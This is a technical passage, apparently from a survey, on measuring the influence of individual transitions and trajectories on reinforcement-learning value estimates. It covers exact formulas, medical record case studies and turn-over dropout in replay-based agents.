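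In the first column, $e_1$ and $e_3$ have the same influence because they are links in one chain. The same holds for longer chains. If the path from A to the reward takes five transitions and no other data affect it, the estimate is $\tfrac12 \times 0.9^4 \times 10 \approx 3.28$. Removing any one of the five cuts the path and brings the estimate to zero, so each has an influence of $-3.28$, including the three in the middle that pass through states with no reward. The five influences add up to $-16.4$, five times the value that could be lost, whereas the influences of duplicates add up to less than the value that could be lost.

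Gottesman and colleagues often found such chains in practice. They point out that showing an expert one suspicious transition from a chain is enough, because removing it has the same effect as removing the whole chain.

They also ran a larger simulation in which an agent crosses a plane in noisy steps and earns rewards along its usual path. They thinned out the data in two regions and drew 200 datasets. In the thinned region that led to rewards, transitions had much more influence than they did where data were dense. In the other thinned region, which led to no rewards, transitions had extremely low influence despite their lack of neighbours. Sparse data therefore make a transition influential only if it leads to rewards, or appears to.

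### When a path can return

The nearest-neighbour formula uses the weights $\Phi$ from the full dataset. Removing transition $j$ can change those weights too, so the formula stays exact only if each chain of links has at most one point where it could lead to $j$. A policy that can return to an earlier state breaks this condition.

Suppose a single state A has two transitions, one that returns to A with no reward and one that ends the episode with a reward of 10. The estimate satisfies $q = (0.9q + 10)/2$, so $q \approx 9.09$. Without the rewarding transition, the only one left returns to A, so the estimate falls to 0, a change of $-9.09$. The formula with the original $\Phi$ gives a change of $-1.65$. Recomputing $\Phi$ without the deleted transition gives the correct change but loses some of the computational saving. The problem does not arise when the state includes the time since the episode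 began and neighbours must have the same time.

### Linear Q-functions

A linear Q-function is a weighted sum of $D$ features, $Q(s,a) = \psi(s,a)^\top w$. Write $\psi_i$ for the features of $(s_i,a_i)$ and $\psi'_i$ for those of the pair that follows, $(s'_i,\pi(s'_i))$. At the point where refitting no longer changes the weights, the least-squares condition is

$$\sum_i \psi_i \left(\psi_i^\top w - r_i - \gamma\, \psi_i'^\top w\right) = 0,$$

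which rearranges to

$$w = C^{-1} b, \qquad C = \sum_i \psi_i\left(\psi_i - \gamma \psi'_i\right)^\top, \qquad b = \sum_i r_i\,\psi_i.$$

The discount factor appears once in $C$. Gottesman and colleagues already include a factor of $\gamma$ in the features of the next pair, but their formula multiplies by $\gamma$ again, so code that follows it as printed will discount twice.

Removing transition $j$ subtracts $\psi_j\psi_j^\top$ from $C$ and adds $\gamma\,\psi_j\psi_j'^\top$. Each of these is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row, and a standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, updates an inverse after such a change without inverting the matrix afresh. Two updates in succession give

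$$B_j = C^{-1} + \frac{C^{-1}\psi_j\psi_j^\top C^{-1}}{1 - \psi_j^\top C^{-1}\psi_j}, \qquad C_{-j}^{-1} = B_j - \frac{\gamma\, B_j\psi_j\psi_j'^\top B_j}{1 + \gamma\,\psi_j'^\top B_j\psi_j},$$

and the new weights are $w_{-j} = C_{-j}^{-1}(b - r_j\psi_j)$.

Because both changes have $\psi_j$ as their column, a single update also works, and its result is easier to interpret:

$$I_{i,j} = -\,\frac{\psi_i^\top C^{-1}\psi_j\;\delta_j}{1 - h_j}, \qquad h_j = \left(\psi_j - \gamma\psi'_j\right)^\top C^{-1}\psi_j.$$

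Here $\delta_j$ is the TD error of the removed transition. The gradient of a linear Q-function is its feature vector, so the numerator has the same form as Koh and Liang's approximation. Dividing by $1 - h_j$ makes the result exact for a full deletion.

With one feature per state, the formula gives $-4.5$ for $e_1$ in the toy dataset and the correct $-9.09$ in the example with the loop. It fails for $e_3$ because $h_j = 1$. Without $e_3$, the data do not determine the value of B, and the linear method, unlike the nearest-neighbour method, has no rule that sets it to zero. When several states share features, removing a transition shifts the weights and so changes estimates throughout the state space.

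Repeated fitting may not reach the weights $C^{-1}b$. Suppose that every transition leads from a pair with the single feature 1 to one with the feature 2, and that all rewards are zero. The correct weight is 0, but each round multiplies the current weight by $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, so any nonzero starting weight diverges. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, stress that such divergence can happen even with unlimited data and a linear function that can represent the true values exactly.

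Convergence depends on a stability condition, which *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2022) relates to the sum of an infinite series much like the one for $\Phi$. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Greenwald and Parr, 2025) shows that fitted Q-evaluation and ordinary TD learning, with or without a target network, are all methods for solving the same linear system, and that one can converge where another does not. The influence formula describes the solution of that system, so it does not describe the output of a procedure that diverges, either on the full data or after the deletion.

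Nearest-neighbour averaging is safer in this respect. An average cannot exceed its largest input, so each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. *Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2018) proves the corresponding result for a method that also chooses the best action, and concludes that there is exactly one solution.

### Importance sampling and whole trajectories

An older approach to off-policy evaluation does without a Q-function. *Importance sampling* averages the returns of recorded episodes, giving more weight to those that $\pi$ would have been likely to produce. If $\mu$ is the policy that collected the data, trajectory $j$ gets the weight

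$$w_j = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)},$$

and the estimate from $N$ trajectories with returns $G_j$ is $\hat v = \frac1N\sum_j w_j G_j$. The weight multiplies over all the steps, so the natural unit to remove is a whole trajectory. The estimate is an ordinary average, and the rule for removing one item from an average applies again:

$$I_j = \frac{\hat v - w_j G_j}{N-1}.$$

A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights, $W$, instead of by $N$. This reduces the variance at the price of some bias. Its influence is

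$$I_j = \frac{w_j}{W - w_j}\left(\hat v - G_j\right).$$

The same trajectory can have a very different influence under the two methods. Suppose that $\mu$ picks one of two actions at random for ten steps and that $\pi$ always picks the first. A trajectory that matches $\pi$ at every step has weight $2^{10} = 1024$, and all others have weight 0. Suppose also that two of 2,048 trajectories match, with returns of 10 and 0. Both methods estimate a value of 5, and removing the trajectory with the return of 10 lowers both estimates by 5. Removing the trajectory with the return of 0 raises the weighted estimate by 5 but the ordinary one by only 0.002. Gottesman and colleagues found the same kind of difference in a cancer simulator, where each estimator had a different set of most influential trajectories.

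The example also shows why importance sampling works poorly over long episodes. With twenty steps, the weight would be about a million, and a dataset of a few thousand trajectories would probably contain no match. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. Fitted Q-evaluation can avoid it by joining pieces of different trajectories, since it only needs data on the states and actions that $\pi$ visits.

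Both formulas assume that the probabilities under $\mu$ are known. Hospital records do not include the probabilities of the doctors' decisions, so analysts often estimate them from the same data. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) emphasise in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* that the weights then depend on that estimate. Removing one trajectory therefore shifts the weights of all the others, and the formulas do not account for this shift.

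### Computing costs

Let $T$ be the number of fitting rounds for the nearest-neighbour method and the trajectory length for importance sampling, and let $N_0$ be the number of start transitions. The orders of magnitude below come from Gottesman and colleagues' analysis for the two Q-function methods, and from the formulas for importance sampling.

| Method | What $N$ counts | Cost of the estimate | Cost of all influences |
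|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Transitions | $N^2T$ | $N N_0$ |
| Linear Q-function | Transitions | $ND^2$ | $ND^3$ |
| Importance sampling | Trajectories | $NT$ | $N$ |

For 10,000 transitions and 100 features, refitting the linear model once per transition would take about $10^{12}$ operations, compared with $10^{10}$ for the updates. The single update needs only matrix-vector products, so computing all total influences takes about $10^8$ operations, the same order as the original fit. The nearest-neighbour method is harder to scale because the estimate itself takes on the order of $N^2$ operations, or $10^{12}$ for a replay buffer of a million transitions.

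The figure of $NN_0$ depends on a shortcut that I would avoid. Gottesman and colleagues skip any transition that has very many others leading to it, arguing that its influence must be small. With the 5% threshold from their experiments, the limit in the toy dataset would be about 44 such incoming transitions. If 50 transitions lead from A to B, another 50 lead from A to C, and only $e_3$ leaves B with the right action, the shortcut skips $e_3$, even though its normalized influence is 100%. Without the shortcut, the calculation needs one term for each neighbour link, which is practical as long as neighbourhoods are small.

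### Why neural Q-functions are different

When their conditions hold, these formulas give the same result as deleting the data and recomputing the estimate. The result applies only to the estimate $\hat v$, which may already have been far from the policy's true value. The policy stays fixed, even if an agent learned it from the removed transition.

The derivations also rely on knowing how the fit changes when a transition is deleted. Formulas for this change exist when the fit is an average or the solution of a linear system. A neural network's parameters come from many gradient steps on a loss with many minima, and no formula gives the final parameters as a function of the data. Jiang and Xie note a similar difference for a related method that looks for a Q-function with the smallest inconsistency between successive values. The method has a closed-form solution with linear functions, but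 it is unclear whether the computation is tractable with neural networks.

Neural networks typically end in a linear layer, as Wu and colleagues mention, which allows a partial workaround. An analyst could freeze the earlier layers, treat their outputs as the features $\psi$, and apply the linear formula. The result would be exact for refitting the last layer, but it would miss the deleted transition's contribution to the features, which may be most of its effect in a deep network. Liu and colleagues account for all the layers in PPO agents by tracing the effect of a small change in one sample's weight through the later gradient steps, but this gives only a first-order approximation.

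## Influential transitions in medical data and the fragility of value estimates

Exact influence scores for every transition are useful only if someone knows how to respond to a large one. Gottesman and colleagues propose flagging every transition whose normalized influence exceeds a threshold, which they set to 5% in their experiments.

If no transition's influence exceeds the threshold, the analyst treats the estimate as stable, though it may still be wrong for other reasons. If some transitions exceed it, an expert judges whether each one is representative, meaning that the recorded action would probably lead from the recorded state to the next one. If the expert accepts them all, the analyst can have some confidence in the estimate. If the expert rejects one, the analyst can discard the estimate, delete the transition and recompute, or restrict the result to starting states whose estimates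 do not depend on it.

An influential transition needs no expert review if it leads to a state where the data contain no similar example of the action the policy would take next. The nearest-neighbour method gives such a *dead end* a value of zero, so the estimate depends on a made-up number. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that the data cannot support an evaluation of the policy, although the dead end shows which data to collect. This check does not work with a linear Q-function, which assigns a value to every state whether or not the data contain similar examples.

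The procedure looks for dead ends only among influential transitions, so it can miss others. Suppose ten transitions leave the same starting state, each earns a reward of 1, and each leads to a dead end. The estimate is 1, and deleting any one transition doesn't change it. No transition's influence exceeds the threshold, so the procedure misses all ten dead ends, even though the estimate covers only the first step of each episode. It would be safer to check every transition that the estimate uses.

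### Four simulated cancer datasets

Gottesman and colleagues first tried the procedure on a simulator of tumour growth. Four numbers describe the patient's state, and each month the policy either gives chemotherapy or does not. The policy under evaluation gives chemotherapy for 15 months and then none until month 30. The data came from a policy that usually did the same but chose at random with probability 0.3. The researchers compared each fitted Q-evaluation estimate with the true value of the policy under evaluation.

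| Dataset | Error | Flagged transitions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many trajectories, predictable responses | Under 1% | None | Reliable |
| Fewer trajectories, predictable responses | 38% | A sequence that ends in a dead end | Impossible to evaluate |
| Somewhat random responses | 8% | Several, all along the expected course | An expert would accept them |
| Random responses with extreme outliers | 23% | Several that start near the expected course and then leave it | An expert would reject them |

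The conclusions in the last two rows are the researchers' own predictions, since no clinician reviewed the simulated patients. We also cannot determine from four illustrative datasets how often a bad estimate would pass the test.

The outliers in the last row pose a further problem because they are genuine outcomes of the simulated treatment. Suppose a treatment earns 1 for 19 patients in 20 and $-10$ for the other, so its true value is 0.45. A dataset of 20 patients with one bad outcome gives exactly that value. The bad outcome has a normalized influence of 122%, and an expert who judges whether it is a likely response will reject it. Deleting it raises the estimate to 1, more than double the true value. I think the expert should instead judge whether the entry is a recording error.

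### Why estimators flag different trajectories

Gottesman and colleagues also applied three importance-sampling estimators to one dataset from the simulator, and each had a different top five trajectories by influence. Two of the estimators were ordinary and weighted importance sampling. The third, *per-decision* importance sampling, weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that point:

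$$\hat v = \frac1N \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_t \gamma^t \left(\prod_{k \le t} \frac{\pi(a_k|s_k)}{\mu(a_k|s_k)}\right) r_t,$$

where the states, actions and rewards are those of trajectory $j$. A trajectory that departs from $\pi$ late therefore still contributes its early rewards.

In the earlier example of 2,048 ten-step trajectories, $\mu$ picks one of two actions at random and $\pi$ always picks the first. If every step earns a reward of 1 without discounting, and every sequence of actions is equally common, two trajectories match $\pi$ throughout and two depart from it only at the last step. All three methods correctly estimate the value as 10, but removing one trajectory has very different effects on their estimates.

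| Trajectory removed | Ordinary | Weighted | Per-decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches $\pi$ at all ten steps | −5.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Departs from $\pi$ at the last step | +0.005 | 0 | −0.5 |

With a 5% threshold, ordinary importance sampling would flag the matching trajectory, with an influence of 50%, and weighted importance sampling would flag nothing. Influence therefore depends on both the dataset and the estimator, and a trajectory that one method flags is not necessarily a faulty record.

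The value of data used to train a policy can similarly depend on the learning algorithm. *Algorithm-Relative Trajectory Valuation in Policy Gradient Control* (2025) reports that, under a basic policy-gradient algorithm, trajectories that carried more information about the system tended to be worth less to the learner. The correlation became positive when the algorithm changed.

### Intensive-care records

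The test on real patient data used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care admissions to a Boston hospital. Gottesman and colleagues selected admissions with dangerously low blood pressure. They used 346 patient trajectories to build a policy and another 346, with 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it. Each state had 29 variables. The 16 actions combined four dose levels of intravenous fluid with four of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The policy chose the most common treatment among the 50 most similar recorded states. The reward depended mainly on the next blood pressure reading, rising from $-1$ at 40 mmHg to 0 at 65 mmHg.

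Six transitions exceeded the 5% threshold. Gottesman and colleagues report an intensive care specialist's assessment of two of them. One had an influence of 29%. If all 346 patients counted equally, each would account for about 0.3%. This transition began with a sharp, untreated drop in blood pressure. The patient was alert, urine output was normal, and blood pressure was otherwise stable. The specialist concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. The team replaced it with the last normal value, 80 mmHg, and the repeated analysis no longer flagged the transition.

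One reading probably mattered so much because the team defined the state to include the lowest pressure since the last action. A single falsely low reading therefore makes a stable patient look severely ill. Few severely ill patients go untreated, so this transition would be a large part of the evidence about what happens without treatment.

In the other case, the patient's consciousness and blood pressure worsened suddenly, but treatment appeared in the record only at the next time step. The intensivist attributed the delay to a wrong time stamp. Moving two fluid treatments one step earlier removed this flag as well.

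These are useful finds in a dataset too large to check by hand. The flags disappeared after the correction, which confirms that the odd entries caused the high influence. Whether the corrected estimate is more accurate remains unknown, because the policy's true value is unknown. The study also relied on one intensivist, who had helped to design the state and the measure of similarity. In a stronger test, several clinicians would judge a mix of flagged and randomly chosen transitions without knowing which were which.

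The 5% threshold is also hard to justify because the percentage depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Suppose every episode lasts 18 steps, the estimate is $-2$, and removing a transition that has neighbours changes it by 0.2, or 10%. Adding 1 to every reward does not affect the ranking of policies or the change of 0.2, but it raises the estimate to 16. The influence therefore falls to 1.25%, and the transition is no longer flagged.

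### Small changes to many records

Lobo and colleagues examined how far small, deliberate changes to the data could move a value estimate. Altering 3 to 5% of the observed states produced errors of more than 340% in an HIV treatment simulator and 100% in Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must climb out of a valley.

The comparison covered five estimators. *Bellman residual minimisation*, a relative of fitted Q-evaluation, fits a Q-function by minimising its squared TD errors. The *weighted doubly robust* method uses importance weights to correct the estimate from such a Q-function. The other three use importance weights alone. The table gives 95% intervals for the error.

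| Estimator | HIV | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | 343–441% | 0.05–0.07% |
| Weighted doubly robust | 140–893% | 0.02–0.03% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 1.4–2.4% | 98–100% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0–0.1% | 100% |
| Per-decision, with weights normalised at each step | 0.1–0.2% | 47–99% |

The share of transitions altered for this table is unclear. Lobo and colleagues give it as 1.0, which would mean all of them if the scale is the same as elsewhere, where they write 5% as 0.05. A separate HIV run with 5% of transitions altered gave errors of 334% for Bellman residual minimisation and 118% for the doubly robust method, so the errors in the HIV column are at least plausible for small shares.

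Across five domains, the two methods that normalise their importance weights were usually the most robust. Lobo and colleagues suggest that normalising limits the effect of any one data point. That does not explain the results on Mountain Car, where both methods failed and the estimates from methods with a Q-function barely changed. An estimator that is robust on one dataset may therefore not be robust on another.

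These errors come from changes designed to do as much damage as possible. Random changes within the same limits had no significant effect, so the results are more relevant to tampering than to ordinary recording errors. In the HIV and cancer simulators, it made little difference whether the attack altered the most influential transitions or randomly chosen ones. Lobo and colleagues suspect this is because all the transitions had similar influence. An estimate can therefore be very sensitive to changes in many records even if no single record stands out, and looking for individual outliers would not reveal this.

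### Groups that hide one another

Removing one transition at a time can also miss a fault that occurs more than once. Suppose the rewarded transition in the toy dataset with states A, B and C is a recording error. If it appears once, its influence is 100%. If it appears twice, each copy has an influence of 0%, but the pair has an influence of 100%. Statisticians call this *masking*, which *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes as one outlier hiding the effect of another.

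Testing every group is impractical because the 6,863 transitions in the intensive-care data form about 24 million pairs and 54 billion groups of three. A common shortcut is to delete the most influential point, recompute all the scores and repeat, but this can miss the duplicated error because neither copy has any influence at the start. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* identifies cases where such greedy searches fail and cases where adding up individual scores fails.

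For ordinary linear regression, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, derive an exact formula for the effect of deleting a group. The same algebra works for the linear Q-function. Let $S$ be the group and $C_{-S}$ the matrix $C$ computed without it. The least-squares condition for the full data makes the products $\psi_i\delta_i$ sum to zero, so the remaining transitions contribute minus the group's total. Solving for the new weights gives

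$$w_{-S} - w = -\,C_{-S}^{-1}\sum_{j \in S} \psi_j\,\delta_j,$$

as long as $C_{-S}$ has an inverse. The contributions in the sum simply add up, but the matrix in front depends on which transitions we delete together. That is why individual influences do not add up to the group's influence.

The formula does not identify which group to test. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) presents a search that handles millions of observations on a single processor thread, and fitting the original model usually takes most of the time. Researchers could use this kind of search to look for repeated faults in medical records if it also works when the targets depend on the fit, as they do in fitted Q-evaluation.

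Konrad and Kuschnig also offer an alternative to a fixed threshold. Every dataset has a most influential group, so they test whether its influence is larger than chance would produce. They set the group aside, split the remaining data into blocks, find the largest influence in each, and fit a distribution to these maxima. When the data contain many extreme values, even a small group can have a very large influence by chance. A 5% effect could therefore be consistent with chance in one hospital's data but unusually large in another's. The test is for ordinary linear regression, and adapting it to value estimates would require care because successive transitions from one patient are not independent.

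### Stable estimates that are still wrong

An estimate can pass every deletion test and still be badly biased. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (Matsson and Johansson, 2021) used weighted importance sampling on MIMIC-III data to evaluate treatment policies for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A policy of never giving patients fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors. Doctors usually treat the sickest patients, so the estimate for a never-treat policy gives those patients almost no weight and comes mostly from mild cases.

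Influence analysis might well miss this bias. If 95 of 100 untreated patients with equal weights survived, removing any one of them would change the estimated survival rate by about 1% at most. Matsson and Johansson argue that inspecting individual samples is not enough to reveal such patterns. Their method summarises the doctors' behaviour with ten representative patient histories, so that a clinician can see the kinds of patient for which the policies differ and the data are missing. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) recommends involving experts earlier, when researchers choose the states and the reward.

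Value estimates that depend extremely on a few patients also remain common. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy in which a language model proposes treatments and a Q-function selects among them. One of the 500 test patients carried two thirds of the total importance weight. The *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same concentration of weight, was 1.9. Under plain weighted importance sampling, removing that one patient would shift the estimate by twice the gap between the original estimate and the patient's return.

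Pei and colleagues use a doubly robust estimator, which also relies on a fitted Q-function and may be less sensitive. Its estimates were still erratic for some of their comparison policies. On a scale from $-1$ to 1, the estimated value of a small network that imitated the doctors was $-0.481$ with the doubly robust method and $+0.583$ with fitted Q-evaluation. Another policy's estimate was 1.136, which is above the highest possible return.

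Both methods estimated a higher value for the language-model policy itself than for the doctors. Pei and colleagues regard such agreement as more informative than either estimate alone, but both methods used the same fitted Q-function, so an error in it could affect both. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends reporting several estimators with the effective sample size, and treating agreement between them only as a diagnostic, because they can share mistaken assumptions.

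## Turn-over dropout in agents that learn from replay

The exact formulas of Gottesman and colleagues require a fixed policy and a fit with a closed-form solution. A deep agent that learns from replay has neither. The influence functions of Koh and Liang don't work here either, because they are derived at parameters where the gradient of a fixed loss is zero.

The critic's update is not the gradient of any fixed loss, even if the policy never changes. For a linear Q-function whose targets come from its current weights, the matrix $C$ from linear fitted Q-evaluation takes the place of the Hessian. Suppose the data consist of one transition from state 1 to state 2, each state has its own feature, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Then

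$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The value of state 2 affects the update of state 1, but not the other way round. A Hessian is always symmetric, so no loss function can produce this update.

A deep agent's targets also shift throughout training. In Hiraoka and colleagues' settings, the target network closes 0.5% of its gap to the trained network at each update, and the agent makes four updates per environment step. Half of any change in the Q-function therefore reaches the targets within about 35 environment steps. The policy also changes, and the average update is not zero when training stops.

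Because the buffer grows during training, older experiences are replayed more often than newer ones, but the standard formula gives them all the same weight, $1/n$. With four batches of 256 per step and uniform sampling, an experience stored at step $t$ is replayed about $1024 \ln(I/t)$ times by step $I$. After 1.5 million steps, an experience from step 15,000 has been replayed about 4,700 times and one from step 1,485,000 only about 10 times. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that influence functions assume a data source independent of the learner, whereas an agent's own actions determine what enters its buffer.

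One could trace an experience through every gradient step instead of assuming a minimum. Kobayashi and colleagues describe such a method for supervised learning, but it stores a copy of the parameters for each training step, which would be six million copies for the agent above.

### A fixed mask for every example

Turn-over dropout requires only one trained network and no Hessian. It modifies dropout, a common technique for reducing overfitting that switches off a random part of the network at each update. Kobayashi and colleagues instead choose a random part once for each training example and switch off that same part whenever the network trains on that example.

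The *mask* $m(z)$ of example $z$ has one element for each unit it can switch off. Each element is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the factor of 2 compensates for the missing half of the network. Whenever $z$ appears in a batch, the same half processes it and receives its gradient. The *flipped mask*, $\tilde m(z) = 2 - m(z)$, selects the other half. After training, the estimated influence of $z$ on a test example is

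$$\hat I(z_{\text{test}}, z) = \ell\left(z_{\text{test}}, f^{\tilde m(z)}\right) - \ell\left(z_{\text{test}}, f^{m(z)}\right),$$

where $f^{m}$ is the trained network with mask $m$ applied. The half that never received gradients from $z$ stands in for a network trained without it.

Each score takes two forward passes. For the language model BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues scored 10,000 training examples against one test example in 35 seconds. Another team had reported 10 minutes for Koh and Liang's method on the same type of graphics card. The masks don't have to be stored, because each example has a random seed that reproduces its mask. Storing them for a million examples and 10,000 masked units would take 1.25 gigabytes.

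There is some evidence that the flipped half behaves as intended. In a BERT model trained on film reviews, the flipped half's loss on the training examples stayed close to its loss on unseen reviews, while the other half overfitted. Liu, Lin and Jaggi (2021), in *Understanding Memorization from the Perspective of Optimization via Efficient Influence Estimation*, gave random labels to 20,000 images of handwritten digits. These images had higher *self-influence* (the influence of an example on its own loss) than correctly labelled ones. Leave-one-out influence should show the same pattern, since a network cannot infer a random label from other images. These results are stronger evidence for the direction of the scores than for their size.

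The masks can make the model worse. Kobayashi and colleagues compared accuracies with and without them:

| Model and data | Layers with masks | Accuracy without masks | Accuracy with masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 5,000 film reviews | Adapters and output layer | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| BERT, 20,000 film reviews | Adapters and output layer | 90.5% | 90.2% |
| VGGNet, 50,000 photographs | All after the 11th | 92.0% | 86.2% |
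| VGGNet with ordinary dropout added | All after the 11th | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Adapters are small trainable modules inserted into a network whose original weights stay frozen. When Kobayashi and colleagues masked all the layers of BERT without adapters, training became unstable, as it did with VGGNet, an image classifier. They therefore left VGGNet's early layers unmasked. Those layers train on every photograph, so every photograph still influences the flipped network. The researchers expect this influence to be small because early layers mostly learn generic image features. BERT with adapters avoids the problem because its original weights don't change during training.

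The data-cleaning experiment gives some evidence that scores from a masked model also apply to an ordinary one. Kobayashi and colleagues used a masked BERT model to choose which film reviews to delete, based on their average influence on 200 electronics reviews, then trained new models without turn-over dropout. Accuracy in these ordinary models rose by 1.3 percentage points, but this result rests on four runs, and the standard deviation without cleaning was 0.9 points.

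### Masking the critic and the policy

Hiraoka and colleagues adapted the method to actor-critic agents in a 2025 paper in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* (RLJ). They call the result *policy iteration with turn-over dropout* (PIToD).

The agent chooses its actions with the full, unmasked policy. It stores each experience as $(s,a,r,s',i)$, where the extra entry $i$ identifies the mask $\mathbf m_i$. It then draws a batch from the buffer. Write $Q^{\mathbf m_i}$, $\bar Q^{\mathbf m_i}$ and $\pi^{\mathbf m_i}$ for the Q-function, the target network and the policy with mask $\mathbf m_i$ applied. Each experience gets a target from its own part of the network,

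$$y_i = r + \gamma\,\bar Q^{\mathbf m_i}(s',a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi^{\mathbf m_i}(\cdot|s'),$$

and the critic's update shrinks the squared gap between prediction and target:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta\,\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal B}\left[\left(Q^{\mathbf m_i}(s,a) - y_i\right)^2\right].$$

The mask applies to the prediction, the target network and the policy that picks the next action. In the example of the robot's stumble after a long stride, the active part of the network might estimate the value of the stride at 9 and that of the next action at 6. The target is then $1 + 0.99 \times 6 = 6.94$, and the TD error is $-2.06$. The gradient update changes only the active part.

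The policy update uses the same mask:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal B}\left[Q^{\mathbf m_i}(s,\tilde a)\right], \qquad \tilde a \sim \pi^{\mathbf m_i}(\cdot|s).$$

The policy update uses only the state from the stored experience. The masked policy generates a new action and the masked Q-function evaluates it, so the recorded action and reward affect the policy only through the Q-function.

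At regular intervals, the algorithm goes through the buffer and scores each entry by comparing part of the network with the whole:

$$\hat I_i = L(Q^{\mathbf w_i}, \pi^{\mathbf w_i}) - L(Q, \pi), \qquad \mathbf w_i = \mathbf 1 - \mathbf m_i.$$

The flipped mask $\mathbf w_i$ selects the part of the network that did not train on $e_i$. Hiraoka and colleagues compute the scores every 5,000 steps when $L$ is a squared TD error, which requires only forward passes. When $L$ is the return, they compute them only every 50,000 steps, because the flipped policy has to act in the environment for whole episodes.

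This formula compares half a network with a whole one, which shifts every score. Suppose the full policy earns 3,000 and a typical half earns 2,800. An entry with no effect then scores $-200$, even though a negative score for return should mean that the entry helped. The shift doesn't change the ranking of entries, because they all share the same second term, but it makes the signs unreliable.

Hiraoka and colleagues also allow $L(Q^{\mathbf m_i}, \pi^{\mathbf m_i})$ as the second term, to bring out the influence of $e_i$ more strongly. The estimate then compares two halves of the network, which removes most of the offset. Kobayashi and colleagues also compare two halves. They tried using the full network instead and found no large improvement.

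The robot experiments use a Soft Actor-Critic version of the algorithm with two Q-functions and compute each target from the lower of the two values. The printed formula for updating the target network keeps only 0.5% of the old weights at each step, which is probably a mistake because 0.5% is usually the share given to the new weights.

### Groups of 5,000 and blocks of 20

An earlier version of the method gave each experience its own mask. Hiraoka, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2023), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?*, found that masking made their agents perform worse. They reduced this loss in performance by keeping 90% of the masked units active and adding layer normalization, which rescales the signals within a layer to a standard range. They withdrew the paper after finding an error that affected its main results.

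The later version keeps layer normalization but drops half of the network instead of a tenth. In preliminary tests, Hiraoka and colleagues found that single experiences had a negligible effect on performance, so each mask now covers a group of 5,000 consecutive experiences. A run of 1.5 million steps has 300 groups. At the Minitaur's pace, a group would cover nearly four minutes of walking and about 12 episodes. A bad score can therefore identify a period of training but not a single experience within it.

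To reduce the harm that masking does to learning, Hiraoka and colleagues also masked groups of parameters instead of individual ones. The policy and each Q-function consist of 20 small networks, or *blocks*, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, and the mask switches whole blocks on or off. A likely reason this works better is that a unit inside a block always receives input from the same units, whereas with masks on individual parameters those inputs change with every experience in the batch.

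They tried blocks and layer normalization separately and together, and the combination earned the highest returns in all four of their robot simulations.

Even with these changes, the agent still differs from the original Soft Actor-Critic agent. Hiraoka and colleagues acknowledge that PIToD may be unsuitable for explaining how the original agent learned. The data-cleaning experiment with BERT suggests scores can carry over to an unmasked model, but a classifier with a fixed dataset is an easier case than an agent whose training data depend on its actions.

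### How much two masks overlap

If two groups had identical masks, flipping one would remove both. Hiraoka and colleagues therefore chose the dropout rate $p$ that makes agreement between masks least likely. Two masks agree on a given block if both switch it off or both leave it on:

$$q = p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 2p^2 - 2p + 1.$$

This is smallest at $p = 0.5$, where $q = 0.5$. On average, two masks over 20 blocks agree on ten of them. If each mask has ten active blocks, about five blocks train on both groups and another five on neither.

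Flipping the mask of group $i$ leaves ten blocks, none of which trained on group $i$. About five of them trained on any other group $k$, the same share as in the full network, where ten of the 20 blocks trained on group $k$. The flipped network thus resembles a smaller ensemble whose members each learned from a random half of the data, except that no half included group $i$.

An overlap of 50% is therefore harmless on average, because the masks are independent and the expected share of blocks trained on group $k$ is the same in the flipped and full networks at any dropout rate. The problem is chance departures from that average, which are large with 20 blocks. If every mask has exactly ten active blocks, the probability that two groups share at least eight of them is 1.2%. Among 300 groups, each group has about three others that overlap with it this much, and flipping its mask also removes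 most of their influence.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the influence of a group is proportional to the share of active blocks that trained on it, and that all $G$ groups have effects of equal size but random sign. Flipping mask $i$ takes the share for group $i$ from one half to zero. For every other group, the share departs from one half by a random amount with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{M-1})$, where $M$ is the number of blocks. Adding up these departures and comparing the total with the effect we want to measure gives

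$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{G-1}{M-1}}.$$

With 300 groups and 20 blocks, the noise is about four times the signal. A group would have to be several times as influential as a typical one to stand out reliably. Either averaging over 16 independent runs or using 300 blocks would bring the ratio down to 1.

The problem is much smaller for self-influence, because a group should affect its own TD errors far more than most other groups do. This is consistent with the robot tests, where the flipped part fitted the group's own targets worse than the masked part did for more than 90% of experiences. These results don't imply that estimates of effects on the return are equally accurate.

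The number of active blocks also varies because Hiraoka and colleagues draw each element of a mask independently. About 2% of masks leave the flipped network with five or fewer blocks. Among 300 groups, about six would have flipped networks this small, and their scores could look unusual regardless of the data.

### The proof and its assumptions

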